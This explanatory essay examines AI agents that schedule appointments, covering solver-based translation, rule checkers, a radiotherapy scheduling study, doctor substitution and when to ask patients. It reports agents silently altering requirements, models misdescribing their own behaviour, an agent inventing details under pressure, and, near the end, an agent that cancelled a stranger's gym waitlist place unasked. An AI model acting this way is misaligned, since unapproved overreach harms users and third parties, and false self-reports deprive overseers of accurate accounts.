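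The result comes from work on ReLoop, a method that looks for missing constraints by changing a number in a constraint and solving the problem again. If the best score doesn't change, the code may have left that constraint out. ReLoop raised the share of correct translations by Claude Opus from 22.6% to 31.1%. But *ORSMT* (2026) tested it on translations already shown to be wrong, and it passed 1,090 of the 1,109 it judged that allowed something the original problem forbids. One difficulty with relying on the score is that leaving out a rule may not change it. In the Wednesday example, the score is 1 with or without the rule about Dr Osei.

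Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, are more optimistic about translation. They tested three models on six factory and warehouse problems and concluded that the models could mostly formulate the problems correctly but had trouble writing working solver code. Only 14.8% of scripts ran correctly when a model wrote the code in one go, compared with 59.3% when several agents divided the work and could look up the solver's documentation. Code that crashes is less dangerous than a mistranslation that runs without an error, because somebody will notice the crash. However, six problems are a small sample, and the warehouse problems with many interdependent parts remained difficult.

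On average, translation did little better than a direct answer in a smaller experiment, in which Sharma and Sharma had nine of their models write solver code for the same 470 reworded problems. The average share of valid schedules was 17% with solver code and 16.5% without. GPT-5.4 improved from 8.5% to 39.6%, and two other models also improved, but six did worse. GPT-5.5, the best model at writing schedules directly, was not among the nine.

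The share of valid schedules varies widely between types of problem, which the overall averages don't show. In the table below, the middle column gives the number of kinds of statement in the problem descriptions, and the other two give the share of valid schedules, averaged over the nine models.

| Type of problem | Kinds of statement | Direct answer | Solver code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop | 3 | 9% | 46% |
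| Projects, one way to do each task | 8 | 2% | 6% |
| Projects, several ways to do each task | 10 | 8% | 11% |
| Nurse rosters, first collection | 15 | 20% | 3% |
| Nurse rosters, second collection | 21 | 63% | 24% |

Job-shop problems contain hundreds of constraints, but nearly all have the same form, so a model that translates the form correctly once can reuse the translation. Nurse rosters contain many different rules about contracts, skills, rest and requests, and the model could mistranslate any of them. This would explain why solver code helped with job-shop problems and hurt with nurse rosters. The comparison can't confirm this explanation, because it counts both code that crashed and code that ran but broke a rule as failures. The university timetables also don't fit the pattern, since none of the nine models produced a valid one by either method.

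A clinic's rules are probably more like those for the nurse rosters than those for the job shop. If so, the clinic would do better to have someone who knows the rules write and test the constraints once, and let the model fill in only what changes with each request, such as the patient's name and preferred times. The model could still misinterpret a patient's request, but it couldn't leave out the rule that a doctor can see only one person at a time.

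### The model proposes and a checker replies

A checker tests a finished schedule against the rules and returns a list of violations, and the model then tries again. Clinics may find a checker easier to build than a full solver because it doesn't have to produce a schedule, but any violation the checker misses will stay in the schedule.

Models have been poor at checking their own work. When Zheng and colleagues asked models to review their trip plans and correct any mistakes, accuracy fell for every model, and it fell more for the stronger ones. *RunAgent* (Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into smaller steps. GPT-4o first lists the constraints in a request. As the agent works through the problem, separate calls to GPT-4o check each relevant result against the constraints one by one and explain any violation.

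On the NATURAL PLAN calendars, RunAgent scored 75.4% without these checks and 81.1% with them. The true figures may be higher, because Srivastava and colleagues examined 188 answers that didn't match the official solution and found 51 of them correct. GPT-4o alone scored 58.3%, so most of the improvement came from other parts of the system, including writing and running code. If a step keeps failing, RunAgent eventually accepts an answer from the model without checking it. A clinic's booking agent should instead stop and ask a member of staff.

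Ordinary code is more dependable than a model for checking a rule that has an exact form. La Malfa and colleagues built a system that translates a planning problem into PDDL, runs a planner, and uses the output of a validation program to decide what to repair. The system raised GPT-5.4's score on a set of delivery problems from 49% to 100%, but raised its score on the calendars by only about two points. Gemini 3 Flash did about equally well with or without the system, so the benefit depends on both the problem and the model.

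A checker can also look for unwanted changes. *ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) pairs each task for a simulated office assistant with a program that tests whether the assistant achieved the goal without side effects, such as inviting the wrong people to a meeting. But if a clinic's checker has no rule that patient A needs Dr Osei, it will approve a schedule that assigns patient A to Dr Lind. And if the same model writes the constraints for both the solver and the checker, it may omit the same rule from both.

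### A year of radiotherapy appointments

*Evaluating a Large Language Model for Radiotherapy Patient Scheduling* (Zhang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed test in a medical setting. The test modeled a department at Johns Hopkins with three linear accelerators, the machines that deliver the radiation. Most patients need a course of treatments on consecutive weekdays, so one new patient can take up time on a machine for weeks.

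The researchers grouped patients into 12 categories with different requirements. These are some of the hard constraints:

- Seven of the 12 categories may use only certain machines.
- New patients start at one of three set times on each machine and never on a Friday.
- One group of breast cancer patients must start on a Monday.
- Patients who need two treatments a day must have at least six hours between them.
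- Patients who need anesthesia must come in the morning.

The simulation covered 260 working days and 1,400 new patients, plus those already in treatment at the start. On an average day, about 90 patients needed 1,655 of the 1,800 minutes available between 7:00 and 17:00. The simulated department was deliberately busier than usual.

ChatGPT 5.4 wrote the schedules directly, without a solver or the ability to run code. For each day, it received a standard prompt with the rules and a second prompt with the current calendar and the new patients. It took about five minutes to respond. A Python program then checked that the schedule included every patient, that no treatments overlapped on a machine and that all the other hard constraints held. The researchers also reviewed randomly chosen schedules by hand.

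### Legal schedules that were still bad

ChatGPT's first schedules weren't good enough. Zhang and colleagues developed the prompt on a separate set of about 40 simulated days and added an instruction for each problem they found.

| Problem in the early schedules | Instruction added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Some patients had no appointment although machines had time | Schedule everyone if possible, and check that nobody is missing |
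| Machines stood idle between treatments | Keep unused gaps as short as possible |
| Second treatments of the day were late, sometimes after closing | Schedule the first treatment early |
| One machine finished hours before the others | Spread the work so that all finish at about the same time |
| The model applied some rules inconsistently | Repeat the most important rules in several places |

The idle gaps, late treatments and uneven use of machines are the most instructive problems, because these schedules obeyed the constraints the researchers had stated. For patients with two treatments a day, the rule required at least six hours between treatments but didn't specify when the first one should happen. If a patient had the first at 11:30, the second could begin no earlier than 17:30, half an hour after the normal end of the day. The schedule was technically acceptable because the department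 allows overtime when necessary, but anyone who works there would see that the patient should have come in early.

The idle gaps were similar. ChatGPT had treated the task as finding a schedule that worked, and a schedule can work even if a machine sits empty for half an hour. Someone who runs the department knows that another patient could have used that time, or that the staff could have gone home sooner. The same goes for a machine that finishes by early afternoon while the other two run until closing. Each appointment in such a schedule is fine on its own, so checking them one by one would not reveal these problems.

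Once these instructions were in place, Zhang and colleagues added preferences one at a time. They first asked ChatGPT to keep each patient's treatments within the same one-hour window during a week, which makes it easier to arrange work and transport. This was a soft constraint, so ChatGPT could break it to satisfy a hard one. ChatGPT met this constraint for 98.7% of treatments, but patients switched machines between consecutive treatments 52% of the time. An instruction to keep patients on the same machine where possible reduced that to 9%.

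Both versions left a lot of unused time on Fridays, when no new patients start, because keeping everyone at their usual time left gaps between appointments. These gaps averaged 170 minutes in the version with fewer machine changes. The researchers therefore told ChatGPT to drop the one-hour window if keeping it would leave a machine idle for more than 20 minutes. The Friday gaps fell to 89 minutes, and the other results barely changed.

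### The solvers and the clinic's own schedule

For comparison, the researchers wrote the same hard constraints as formulas. If s₁ and s₂ are the starting times of a patient's two treatments in minutes, for example, the six-hour rule is

s₂ ≥ s₁ + 360

They combined the preferences into a single cost:

Z = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + w₈P₈

Each P measures something undesirable, and its weight w determines how much it counts. Seven of them measure idle gaps, machines that finish at different times, departures from a patient's usual time, machine changes, treatments after 16:00, overtime and a late end to the day. The eighth is another measure of how spread out the schedule is. Together, the eight measures cover the three faults that appeared in ChatGPT's early schedules. If the researchers had left those faults out of the cost function, a solver could have produced them too.

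To reduce this cost, they used a simple heuristic, which places appointments one at a time in the lowest-cost valid slot, and CP-SAT, a widely used solver. They ran each method with two sets of weights, one balanced and one that favored finishing early.

| Method | Idle minutes per day | Machine changes | Treatments within the one-hour window | Days with overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, regular times | 57 | 52% | 99% | 1% |
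| ChatGPT, also same machine | 63 | 9% | 99% | 1% |
| ChatGPT, also shorter gaps | 47 | 11% | 99% | 1% |
| Heuristic, balanced | 123 | 24% | 94% | 16% |
| Heuristic, early finish | 52 | 41% | 73% | 5% |
| CP-SAT, balanced | 94 | 5% | 90% | 29% |
| CP-SAT, early finish | 58 | 21% | 45% | 20% |

All seven methods satisfied the hard constraints, and ChatGPT's last version achieved the best overall compromise in the table. This is weak evidence that a language model searches better than a solver. CP-SAT planned one day at a time under a time limit, and the researchers didn't tune its weights thoroughly, but they had refined ChatGPT's prompt over 40 days of practice data. The cost formula also lacks a term for the one-hour window, though it penalizes departures from a patient's usual time, so the solvers were partly evaluated on a target they weren't given. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that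 ChatGPT is superior, but see its advantage in letting staff change priorities in plain language, without reformulating an equation.

They then compared all seven methods with six weeks of the clinic's real schedule, which contained 2,043 appointments. The clinic's machines were idle for an average of 466 minutes a day, and 87% of treatments fell within the one-hour window. ChatGPT's last version reduced idle time to 130 minutes and kept 99.5% of treatments within the window, with slightly more machine changes (7.7% compared with 5.6%). The clinic's schedule ran over on one day in five, while none of the computer-generated schedules did.

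Even the simple heuristic eliminated overtime, which suggests that the comparison was easier than the real job. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic's staff may have worked under constraints that the study didn't record. The computer schedules obeyed the recorded rules, but they were never used with patients, and the study didn't cover phoning patients, negotiating other times or getting their agreement.

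### Ten impossible requests

The researchers also tested ten kinds of impossible request. Some were for a new patient to start on a Friday or for a breast cancer patient in the Monday group to start on another day. Others involved more new patients than the nine starting times available across the three machines. ChatGPT identified and explained the conflict every time and suggested a remedy, such as the next permitted day or a staff review. It never broke a rule to make a request fit without saying so.

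This result looks far better than those from the simulated hospital and its related worlds, where models missed most of the impossible cases, but the tasks were quite different. The radiotherapy prompt listed the rules that the requests broke and included instructions for handling such requests. ChatGPT often had to compare one date or one count with a stated limit, whereas the older models in the simulated worlds had to rule out every sequence of actions.

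The result is still useful for a clinic, because many impossible requests are of this simple kind. A prompt that tells the agent what to do when a request breaks a rule takes little effort to write, and in this test it was enough. The test doesn't show how ChatGPT would handle a conflict the prompt didn't cover, such as a machine that is out of service.

### Would enough rules close the gap?

One encouraging reading of the radiotherapy study is that if a schedule obeys every rule and is still bad, a rule is missing and the clinic can add it. The researchers fixed the faults in the early schedules with five instructions, which they had to write only once. The finished prompt then produced good results on 260 days that hadn't been used to develop it. With a long enough list of rules, ChatGPT's schedules might be as good as an experienced scheduler's.

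However, each of those instructions exists because a person looked at a bad schedule and noticed the fault. The checking program couldn't have caught the idle gaps or the uneven use of the machines, since it approves any schedule that satisfies the rules it contains. A solver couldn't have caught them either, because it would have found the best schedule according to an incomplete formula. The researchers already knew what the instructions say about radiotherapy, but they only realized they had to state it when they saw the schedules produced without it.

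We can't tell from the published results how many such rules are still missing, because nobody can measure a fault they haven't thought of. Even a known fault can go unmeasured. None of the study's seven quality measures covers how evenly work was divided among the machines, although the researchers had to correct an uneven division during development.

New rules can also cause new faults. The preference for regular treatment times produced the long gaps on Fridays, and someone had to notice the gaps before the researchers could write the 20-minute rule. Clinics buy machines and change treatments, and because of the qualification problem, no list of conditions is ever complete. The encouraging view is therefore right about faults that someone has already seen, but a clinic can't expect to finish the list before it starts using the agent.

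A model might be able to find some of the missing rules itself. RunAgent prompts GPT-4o to list constraints that a request only implies, but to leave out goals such as minimizing something, which would exclude the goal of keeping gaps short. A clinic could instead ask a model to criticize a schedule that has passed every check. The car wash experiments suggest that this might bring out knowledge the model didn't use when it wrote the schedule. They also suggest that the model would invent some problems, so a person would have to decide which of its suggestions should become rules. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and they want expert schedulers to review and approve every schedule.

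Such reviews would be most useful in the first weeks and after any change to the machines, the treatments or the prompt. If experienced staff check the schedules for many ordinary days without finding a new kind of fault, the clinic has some reason to trust the rules on such days, but less when a machine breaks down, because the study didn't simulate breakdowns.

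## Substitution: what may change when a request cannot be met

When no slot fits a patient's request, someone has to decide which part of it to give up. A relaxation gives up or loosens one requirement so that the others can be met. A substitution is a relaxation that replaces a named person or thing with another, as when the agent booked Dr Lind instead of Dr Osei.

The advice to change as little as possible doesn't determine what to change in the appointment example, because three different changes are equally small.

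### Three equally small changes

The patient's request has three requirements: the person (Dr Osei), the day (Tuesday) and the hour (10:00). The slot must also be free in the calendar, which is a hard constraint. No free slot meets all three requirements, but a free slot exists for any two of them.

| Requirement given up | Slot that then fits |
|---|---|
| Person | Dr Lind, Tuesday 10:00 |
| Day | Dr Osei, Thursday 10:00 |
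| Hour | Dr Osei, Tuesday 15:00 |

Researchers who work on constraints call each of these a minimal correction set. A correction set is a group of requirements whose removal lets the remaining ones hold together, and it is minimal if nothing in it is superfluous. *Goanna* (2024), which describes a tool for finding errors in programs written in the language Haskell, gives the formal version. A set M is a minimal correction set of the constraints C if

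C \ M is satisfiable, and

C \ S is unsatisfiable for every proper subset S of M.

*Exact and approximate determination of the Pareto set using minimal correction subsets* (2022) allows only soft constraints in a correction set and requires the remaining soft constraints to be satisfiable along with all the hard ones. In the clinic example, this stops the agent from dropping the rule that the slot must be free and booking two patients at once.

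Here C is {person, day, hour}. No slot meets all three requirements, but a slot fits if the agent removes any one of them. So {person}, {day} and {hour} are each a minimal correction set. An agent that follows the advice to change as little as possible may book any of the three slots, including Dr Lind's.

Weights can break the tie, much as they helped choose among the valid Wednesday schedules. Suppose this patient gives the person a weight of 0.60, the day 0.25 and the hour 0.15 (invented numbers). The penalty for a correction set is the total weight of what it gives up.

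Changing the hour carries a penalty of 0.15, changing the day 0.25 and changing the person 0.60. The agent should therefore change the hour and propose Dr Osei at 15:00 on Tuesday. Booking Dr Lind is the worst of the three options, with four times the penalty.

Counting changes can even lead an agent to choose the worse substitution. Suppose Dr Osei's only free slot were Thursday at 15:00. The minimal correction sets would then be {person} and {day, hour}. The second is minimal because changing only the day or only the hour isn't enough. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) distinguishes a set that nobody can improve by adding or removing members from a set of the best possible size. An agent that counted changes would switch the doctor, but by the weights, moving both the day and the hour is better, at 0.40 against 0.60.

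One weight per requirement is still crude, because it treats every change to that requirement as equally bad. A move from 10:00 to 10:30 is easier on most people than a move to 15:00, and a patient who doesn't care much about the hour may have to collect a child from school at 15:00. Adding the weights also assumes that one inconvenience doesn't make another easier or harder to bear.

### When a different person will do

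How much it matters who is booked depends on what the appointment is for. Someone with a dripping tap may ask for the plumber who came last time only because that number is still in their phone. In that case any competent plumber will do, and an agent that waited a week for the same one would be following the request too literally.

Someone who asks for their own therapist has usually spent months telling that person things they have told nobody else. With another therapist at the same hour, the client would have to start over, and may not want to. Yet both requests consist of a name, a day and an hour, so a booking tool would store them in the same way.

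An urgent symptom changes the weights for the same patient. If a rash is spreading quickly, seeing Dr Lind today is better than seeing Dr Osei on Thursday, even for someone who would normally wait a month for Dr Osei. An agent therefore has to set the weights for each request and can't just store them once in the patient's file. For some symptoms, being seen today should be a hard constraint that no preference can outweigh, and for others the patient should call an ambulance instead of booking an appointment.

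Some meetings only serve their purpose if a particular person attends. An employee who asks for half an hour with a manager to settle a quarrel between the two of them can't settle it with the manager's deputy. The agent should treat the manager's attendance as a hard constraint and change the time instead, or report that no time is available.

A name can also stand for an unstated requirement. The patient may want Dr Osei because Dr Osei speaks their first language, or is the only doctor there who gives a certain injection. Another doctor who speaks that language or gives that injection would then be a good substitute. A patient who wants a second opinion on Dr Osei's diagnosis, however, would accept anyone except Dr Osei.

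Switching doctors for an ordinary appointment matters more than switching plumbers but less than switching therapists. Research on continuity of care, which means seeing the same doctor over time, suggests that the choice can affect health as well as comfort. Pereira Gray and colleagues (2018), in *Continuity of care with doctors*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 18 linked greater continuity to lower death rates. These studies were observational, so they can't prove that keeping the same doctor prolonged anyone's life, and people who become seriously ill may see more doctors because they are ill. One visit to Dr Lind is also much less disruptive than losing a regular doctor. But an agent that handles every booking at a clinic, and switches doctors whenever that is quickest, could reduce continuity for all its patients even if no single booking looks like a mistake.

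### What agents do when nothing matches

*HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle a search that returns no results. The agents' task was to help people in Indiana find social services, such as food pantries and tax help, in a database of 3,971 real entries. Seven language models each held 240 conversations with users played by another model, GPT-4.1-mini.

In half of the conversations, nothing in the database matched what the user first asked for. Each of these users had an acceptable alternative in mind, such as a different town, but would reveal it only if the agent asked whether that part of the request could change. The agents' instructions told them to ask. These are the shares of conversations that ended with exactly the right services, for four of the seven models:

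| Model | First request had a match | First request had no match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8% | 30.0% |

The other three models also dropped, by 23 to 43 points. Some agents may have run out of turns rather than neglected to ask, because the researchers stopped conversations after eight turns and those with no initial match took longer.

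In one logged conversation, an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B relaxed a request on its own. The user wanted tax help in a particular postal area on Friday between 12:30 and 14:30. When the search found nothing, the agent removed the time and searched again. That also failed, so it widened the area to a whole county and recommended an office there. The user wanted to keep the Friday slot but would have accepted another town, though the agent guessed wrongly about where. One question about the location would have solved the problem. Li and colleagues list overly broad searches among several common failures after an empty result, but they don't report how often each occurred.

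A related question is whether agents admit to such changes. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTHABIT*, had 18 models carry out 86 everyday tasks three times each, which gave 4,644 runs. A language model that didn't know which agent it was judging then sorted each run on 23 kinds of behavior. One of these concerns requests whose requirements can't all be met, and has four labels:

- The agent explains the conflict and offers an alternative.
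- It explains the conflict but offers nothing.
- It moves to a workable version without saying that the original was impossible.
- It appears to fulfil the request but has broken or altered a requirement without saying so.

Most GPT and Claude models usually explained the conflict and offered an alternative, although some of the smaller ones didn't. Google's models, and to a lesser extent Qwen models, more often changed or broke a requirement without making this clear. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 84% of a sample covering all 23 behaviors, so the broad differences between families are more reliable than small differences between models.

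The researchers also asked 14 of the models how they usually behave. All 140 answers described explaining the conflict and offering an alternative. In the runs, these models did so 42.8% of the time on average. A clinic that wants to know how its agent treats impossible requests will have to watch it work, because the agent's own account is a very poor guide here.

Telling a user about a substitution is not the same as getting permission for it. If an agent proposes a travel plan and mentions that it swapped one hotel for another, the traveler can object before paying. A booking agent that reports "Dr Osei was full, so I booked Dr Lind" is honest about the change, but a patient who objects has to undo the booking.

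### Why the doctor might be the part that changes

Neither study measured whether agents give up a requested person more readily than a requested time. There are at least three reasons to expect that they might, some better supported than others.

The search tool may determine which substitute the agent offers. If a clinic's tool lists open slots for a given date, a search for Tuesday at ten returns Dr Lind but not Dr Osei's opening on Thursday. The agent sees one slot that nearly fits and would need another search to find the alternatives. The conversation about tax help is consistent with this, since the search tool required only a type of service, and the agent kept that and changed optional fields. But that is one conversation, and the agent would probably have kept the type of service anyway. A clinic could easily test the explanation by making the tool return the named doctor's next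 few openings alongside the other doctors' openings.

Rewards for completion could have a similar effect. If developers train or grade an agent on finished bookings, a booking with Dr Lind counts as a success and an open question to the patient doesn't. *MIRAGE-Bench* tentatively suggests a similar cause for its agents' clicks on buttons that didn't exist. The hypothesis is reasonable, but neither *MIRAGE-Bench* nor the two studies above compared agents trained with different rewards.

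The remaining explanation is that a name becomes one more field in the tool call. A booking tool has inputs for the doctor, the date and the time, and the call doesn't mark any of them as more important than the others. If the patient mentions having seen Dr Osei for ten years, the tool has no input for that. This explanation has the best support, because experiments have tested systems that detect conflicts among requirements without information about what the user cares about.

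### Finding the conflict with a solver

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, built a travel planner that repairs impossible requests. It works like this:

1. A language model translates the request into constraints for a solver.
2. If no plan satisfies them, the solver returns an unsatisfiable core, a group of constraints that can't all be true together.
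3. The language model reads the core, looks up more information if it needs to, and suggests a change.
4. The user can accept the suggestion, refuse it, state a preference or propose something else.
5. The model edits the constraints and the solver tries again.

In their example, the solver reports that the first flight is invalid. The model checks and finds no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford. It then searches for cities that do have flights and suggests going to one of them.

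This is the same kind of substitution as in the Lind booking, but it changes a city rather than a doctor. The solver established only that the flight was a problem, and the language model proposed changing the destination. Whether that is a good substitute depends on the trip. Someone who wants a few days away may be happy with another city, but someone going to a wedding in Rockford would rather fly to a nearbyahead airport and drive. Unlike the appointment agent, the planner shows the user its suggestion, but it goes ahead with it if the user gives no feedback.

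With GPT-4 as the language model, the planner turned an average of 81.6% of the impossible requests in one collection and 91.7% in another into requests it could solve. The two collections contained only 51 requests in total. Many were hard to repair, since 27 of the 39 in the larger collection failed for more than one reason. But a request counted as repaired once a plan existed, and the users were simulated, so the results don't show how many travelers would have wanted the plan.

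*A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery* (Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul, 2026) uses a similar division of labor for people who rent computing services. Ordinary code compares the request with the providers' catalogs. If nothing fits, the code reports which requirements failed instead of returning the nearest match. A language model then describes several ways to relax the requirements in plain language, giving priority to small changes, and the user chooses among them in a single turn.

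For 83.3% of the conflicts, the first five suggestions included at least one that the researchers had judged acceptable in advance. The experiments didn't test how users would choose among the suggestions, because no users took part and the system always took the smallest relaxation. That rule doesn't determine which relaxation to take when several are the same size, as with {person}, {day} and {hour}.

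### Working out what matters to the user

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether an agent could learn the priorities from the conversation, using 122 car requests that no car in the catalog fully met. Each request combined four fixed features, such as the make and the type of transmission, with two or four preferences, such as a maximum price, a minimum fuel economy or a particular model.

Kurmaz gave each preference a random hidden weight. The correct choice was to give up the preference with the lowest weight and then pick the car that scored best on the weights. GPT-5 turned the weights into a short description of a buyer. One buyer, for example, is set on a Buick Verano, would like it to run on premium unleaded, and says the fuel is the more flexible preference. The agent never saw this description, so it had to ask about each preference, and a language model answered as the buyer.

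Random weights make the test stricter because an agent that relied on what car buyers typically want would often be wrong. The agent had to listen to this buyer.

Kurmaz compared three ways of inferring the priorities:

- Local weighting scores each preference from 0 to 1 as soon as the buyer has answered the question about it.
- Global weighting waits until the conversation is over and then assigns all the weights together.
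- Pairwise ranking asks the model which of two preferences matters more, for every pair and in both orders, and counts the wins.

There were also two baselines that ignore priorities. The greedy method drops whichever preference leaves the shortest non-empty list of cars. The other imitates the solver-based repair by Hao and colleagues but doesn't ask the buyer to approve the change.

The models were Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which are small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, before any extra training, on the requests that most resemble the one for Dr Osei. Each of these requests has four preferences, and dropping any one of them brings up at least one car.

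| Method | Recommended a car | Gave up the right preference | Recommended the right car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local weighting | 85% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Global weighting | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| Pairwise ranking | 100% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Greedy | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Solver-style repair | 100% | 10% | 5% |

The solver-style method always returned a car from the database, but it was the right car for the buyer only one time in twenty. This supports the idea that priorities get lost when a request becomes a set of equally weighted fields.

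The last three methods did worse than guessing, which would pick the right preference a quarter of the time. This is partly because the agent sometimes missed a preference during the conversation, so it found a car straight away and never noticed a conflict. With pairwise ranking, this happened in 30% of conversations.

Kurmaz writes that all three ways of inferring priorities beat the baselines, but the detailed results are more mixed. Pairwise ranking often did no better than the greedy method. Local weighting, the best method in the table, gave up the right preference only 25% of the time with Gemma-2-9B and 20% with Llama-3-8B. It also reached a dead end more often than the others, especially when only one relaxation would work.

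Kurmaz then trained Qwen3-8B on four-fifths of the requests, using examples of good answers and pairs of right and wrong relaxations, and tested it on the rest. With global weighting, the share of cases in which it gave up the right preference rose from 40% to 56%. With local weighting, the share in which it recommended the right car rose from 36% to 48%. These are the best results after training, and they come from different methods. The test set had only about 25 requests, so each one counts for about four percentage points, and the difference between 56% for global weighting and 52% for local weighting is a single request.

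Larger models would presumably do better, and Kurmaz cites limited computing power as the reason for not testing them. However, the simulated buyers were unusually helpful. When asked about the fuel, one replied that it was "a nice-to-have". A patient who asks for Dr Osei on Tuesday at ten may give no hint about which parts of the request can change, and then even a perfect listener could not tell.

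### When the agent should ask

The simplest way to find out is to ask, but a question takes up the patient's time and delays the booking. Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the cost of a wrong choice and q the cost of a question. Acting on the guess costs p · L on average. Asking costs q, and if the patient's answer settles the matter, no mistake remains. So the agent should ask when

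p · L > q

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the patient's time. The other numbers in the table are also invented, and mistakes are measured in minutes of trouble.

| What the agent would do without asking | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Average cost | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send any free plumber | 5% | 20 | 1 | No |
| Book Dr Osei at 15:00 | 30% | 60 | 18 | Yes |
| Book Dr Lind at 10:00 | 85% | 60 | 51 | Yes |
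| Book Dr Osei at 15:00, with an easy way to cancel | 30% | 5 | 1.5 | No |

The agent should ask about Dr Osei's afternoon slot even though it is the best guess. Asking is only 2/60, or about 3%, as much trouble as making a mistake, so the agent would have to be about 97% sure of its guess to skip the question.

The last row shows that designers can change the answer by making mistakes easier to undo. Booking first is reasonable if the patient gets a message straight away and can cancel with one tap, but not if the patient doesn't read the message until Monday night. A provisional booking also keeps other patients from taking the slot.

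The results for cars show roughly how accurate a guess needs to be. An agent that gives up the right requirement 56% of the time is wrong 44% of the time, so it should ask whenever a mistake would waste more time than about 2.3 questions take. Even an agent that is right 95% of the time should ask once a mistake would waste more time than 20 questions take, which is 40 minutes in this example. Patients can easily lose that much time by visiting the wrong doctor.

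One could object that people use an agent to avoid this back-and-forth, and that if it asks about everything, phoning the clinic would be just as easy.

But the rule doesn't require a question about every request. Suppose a clinic's agent gets 100 requests a day and 80 of them fit the calendar exactly, so it books those without asking. If it asks one question about each of the other 20, the questions take 40 minutes of patients' time in total. If it guesses instead and is wrong 30% of the time, and each mistake takes an hour, the mistakes take six hours.

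The objection is stronger against the assumption that every question is equally burdensome. The fifth question in a conversation annoys people more than the first, and someone who is tired of questions may agree to anything, which makes the answer less useful. Waiting for a reply also carries a risk. If there is a 10% chance that somebody else takes Dr Osei's afternoon slot in the meantime, and losing it means losing an hour, the expected loss from asking is eight minutes rather than two, still less than the 18 in the example. For the patient with the spreading rash, a delay could do far more harm than seeing the wrong doctor, so the agent should secure today's slot first and ask afterward.

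HoosierHelp included simulated users who were impatient and complained about the number of questions. GPT-5.4 found the right services for them 81% of the time, as often as for ordinary users, and Qwen3.7-Max dropped only from 85% to 79%. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated users had instructions to keep answering, whereas a real caller can hang up. Impatience can also lead an agent to invent answers. When a user looking for housing help told GPT-4.1-mini to hurry, it filled in a day, a time and a county that the user hadn't mentioned.

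Agents can often get the same information with fewer questions. Showing every option at once, as Meflah and colleagues do, replaces three questions with one. The agent can also ask before a problem arises, while the patient is already typing: "If Dr Osei isn't free then, would you prefer another time or another doctor?" A clinic could store the answer for routine visits, as long as the agent asks again when the symptom is new or urgent.

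For some tasks, an agent can avoid asking a question by covering every likely answer. Song and colleagues give the example of a parent who wants to limit a child's time on a tablet. Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several. The extra instructions gave the parent a little more to read. But an appointment agent that booked all three slots to be safe would take two of them away from other patients.

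The rule also needs a value for p, and the agent's confidence is a poor source, given how wrong the models were about their usual behavior. A clinic could count how often patients reject or change what the agent booked, but that count would be too low because some patients will regret seeing Dr Lind and not complain. Until it has better figures, the clinic could adopt a cruder policy that lets the agent suggest other times and doctors but never change the doctor unless the patient agrees.

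For the patient in the example, one message is enough: "Dr Osei is booked at 10:00 on Tuesday but is free on Tuesday at 15:00 and on Thursday at 10:00. You could also see Dr Lind on Tuesday at 10:00. Which would you like?" The agent can use its guess about the weights to decide which option to list first. If the patient doesn't reply, the agent could hold the afternoon slot for an hour or two, but it shouldn't take silence as agreement to see Dr Lind.

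## Acceptable: actions that work but were not authorized

An agent can ask its patient what they want, but a booking can affect other people too. If the patient insists on Dr Osei on Tuesday at ten and someone else has that slot, an agent that can cancel anyone's appointment can free it by cancelling the other patient's confirmed appointment without consulting them.

### Who has to approve a booking

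Four different things can count in favor of an action:

- The software permits it, meaning that it accepts the action from the agent's account. Engineers call the check that decides this authorization.
- The user asked for it.
- The user would endorse it if they knew how the agent was going to do it and what it would cost.
- The other people it affects have consented, either directly or by accepting rules that allow it.

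| What the agent does | Software permits | User asked | User would endorse | Others have consented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books Dr Osei on Thursday after the patient chooses it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Adds the patient to Dr Osei's waitlist unasked | yes | no | probably | yes |
| Books Dr Lind without asking | yes | no | unknown | yes |
| Cancels another patient's visit because the user said "do whatever it takes" | yes, if faulty | arguably | probably not | no |
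| Cancels another patient's visit because the user told it to | yes, if faulty | yes | yes | no |
| Swaps two patients' slots after both agree, at a clinic that bars swaps | no | yes | yes | yes |

A tool call either works or returns an error, so an agent quickly learns whether the software accepts an action. It gets no such clear answer about what the user would endorse, which it has to predict by interpreting the request, and it usually has no contact with anyone else. If it relies on the clearest signal, it will treat everything the software accepts as allowed.

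The patient's request alone is also a poor guide to what is acceptable. Few patients would mind if an agent put them on a waitlist without being told to, and an agent that did only what they explicitly asked for would be of little use. But a patient can also ask an agent to give away something the patient has no right to give.

A patient can book a free slot with the consent of everyone affected, because people who use a clinic accept, in effect, that free slots go to whoever books first. Someone who wanted Thursday at ten and finds it taken has lost something, but the clinic can fairly ask them to bear that loss. Nobody accepts a rule that lets a stranger's software delete an appointment they already have.

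### A stranger's place on a gym waitlist

The closest thing to a documented case involves gym bookings. ABC News in Australia reported it on 10 August 2026, and The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* describes it in detail. A man identified only as Andrew asked an agent to book his gym classes. He was using Anthropic's Claude with OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and messages. The agent found that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

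Andrew was fourth on the waitlist for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It replied that it had already tried cancelling the first person's place and that this had worked, so Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't, because the booking software let users cancel other people's places but add only themselves to a list. The person who lost their place would have to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

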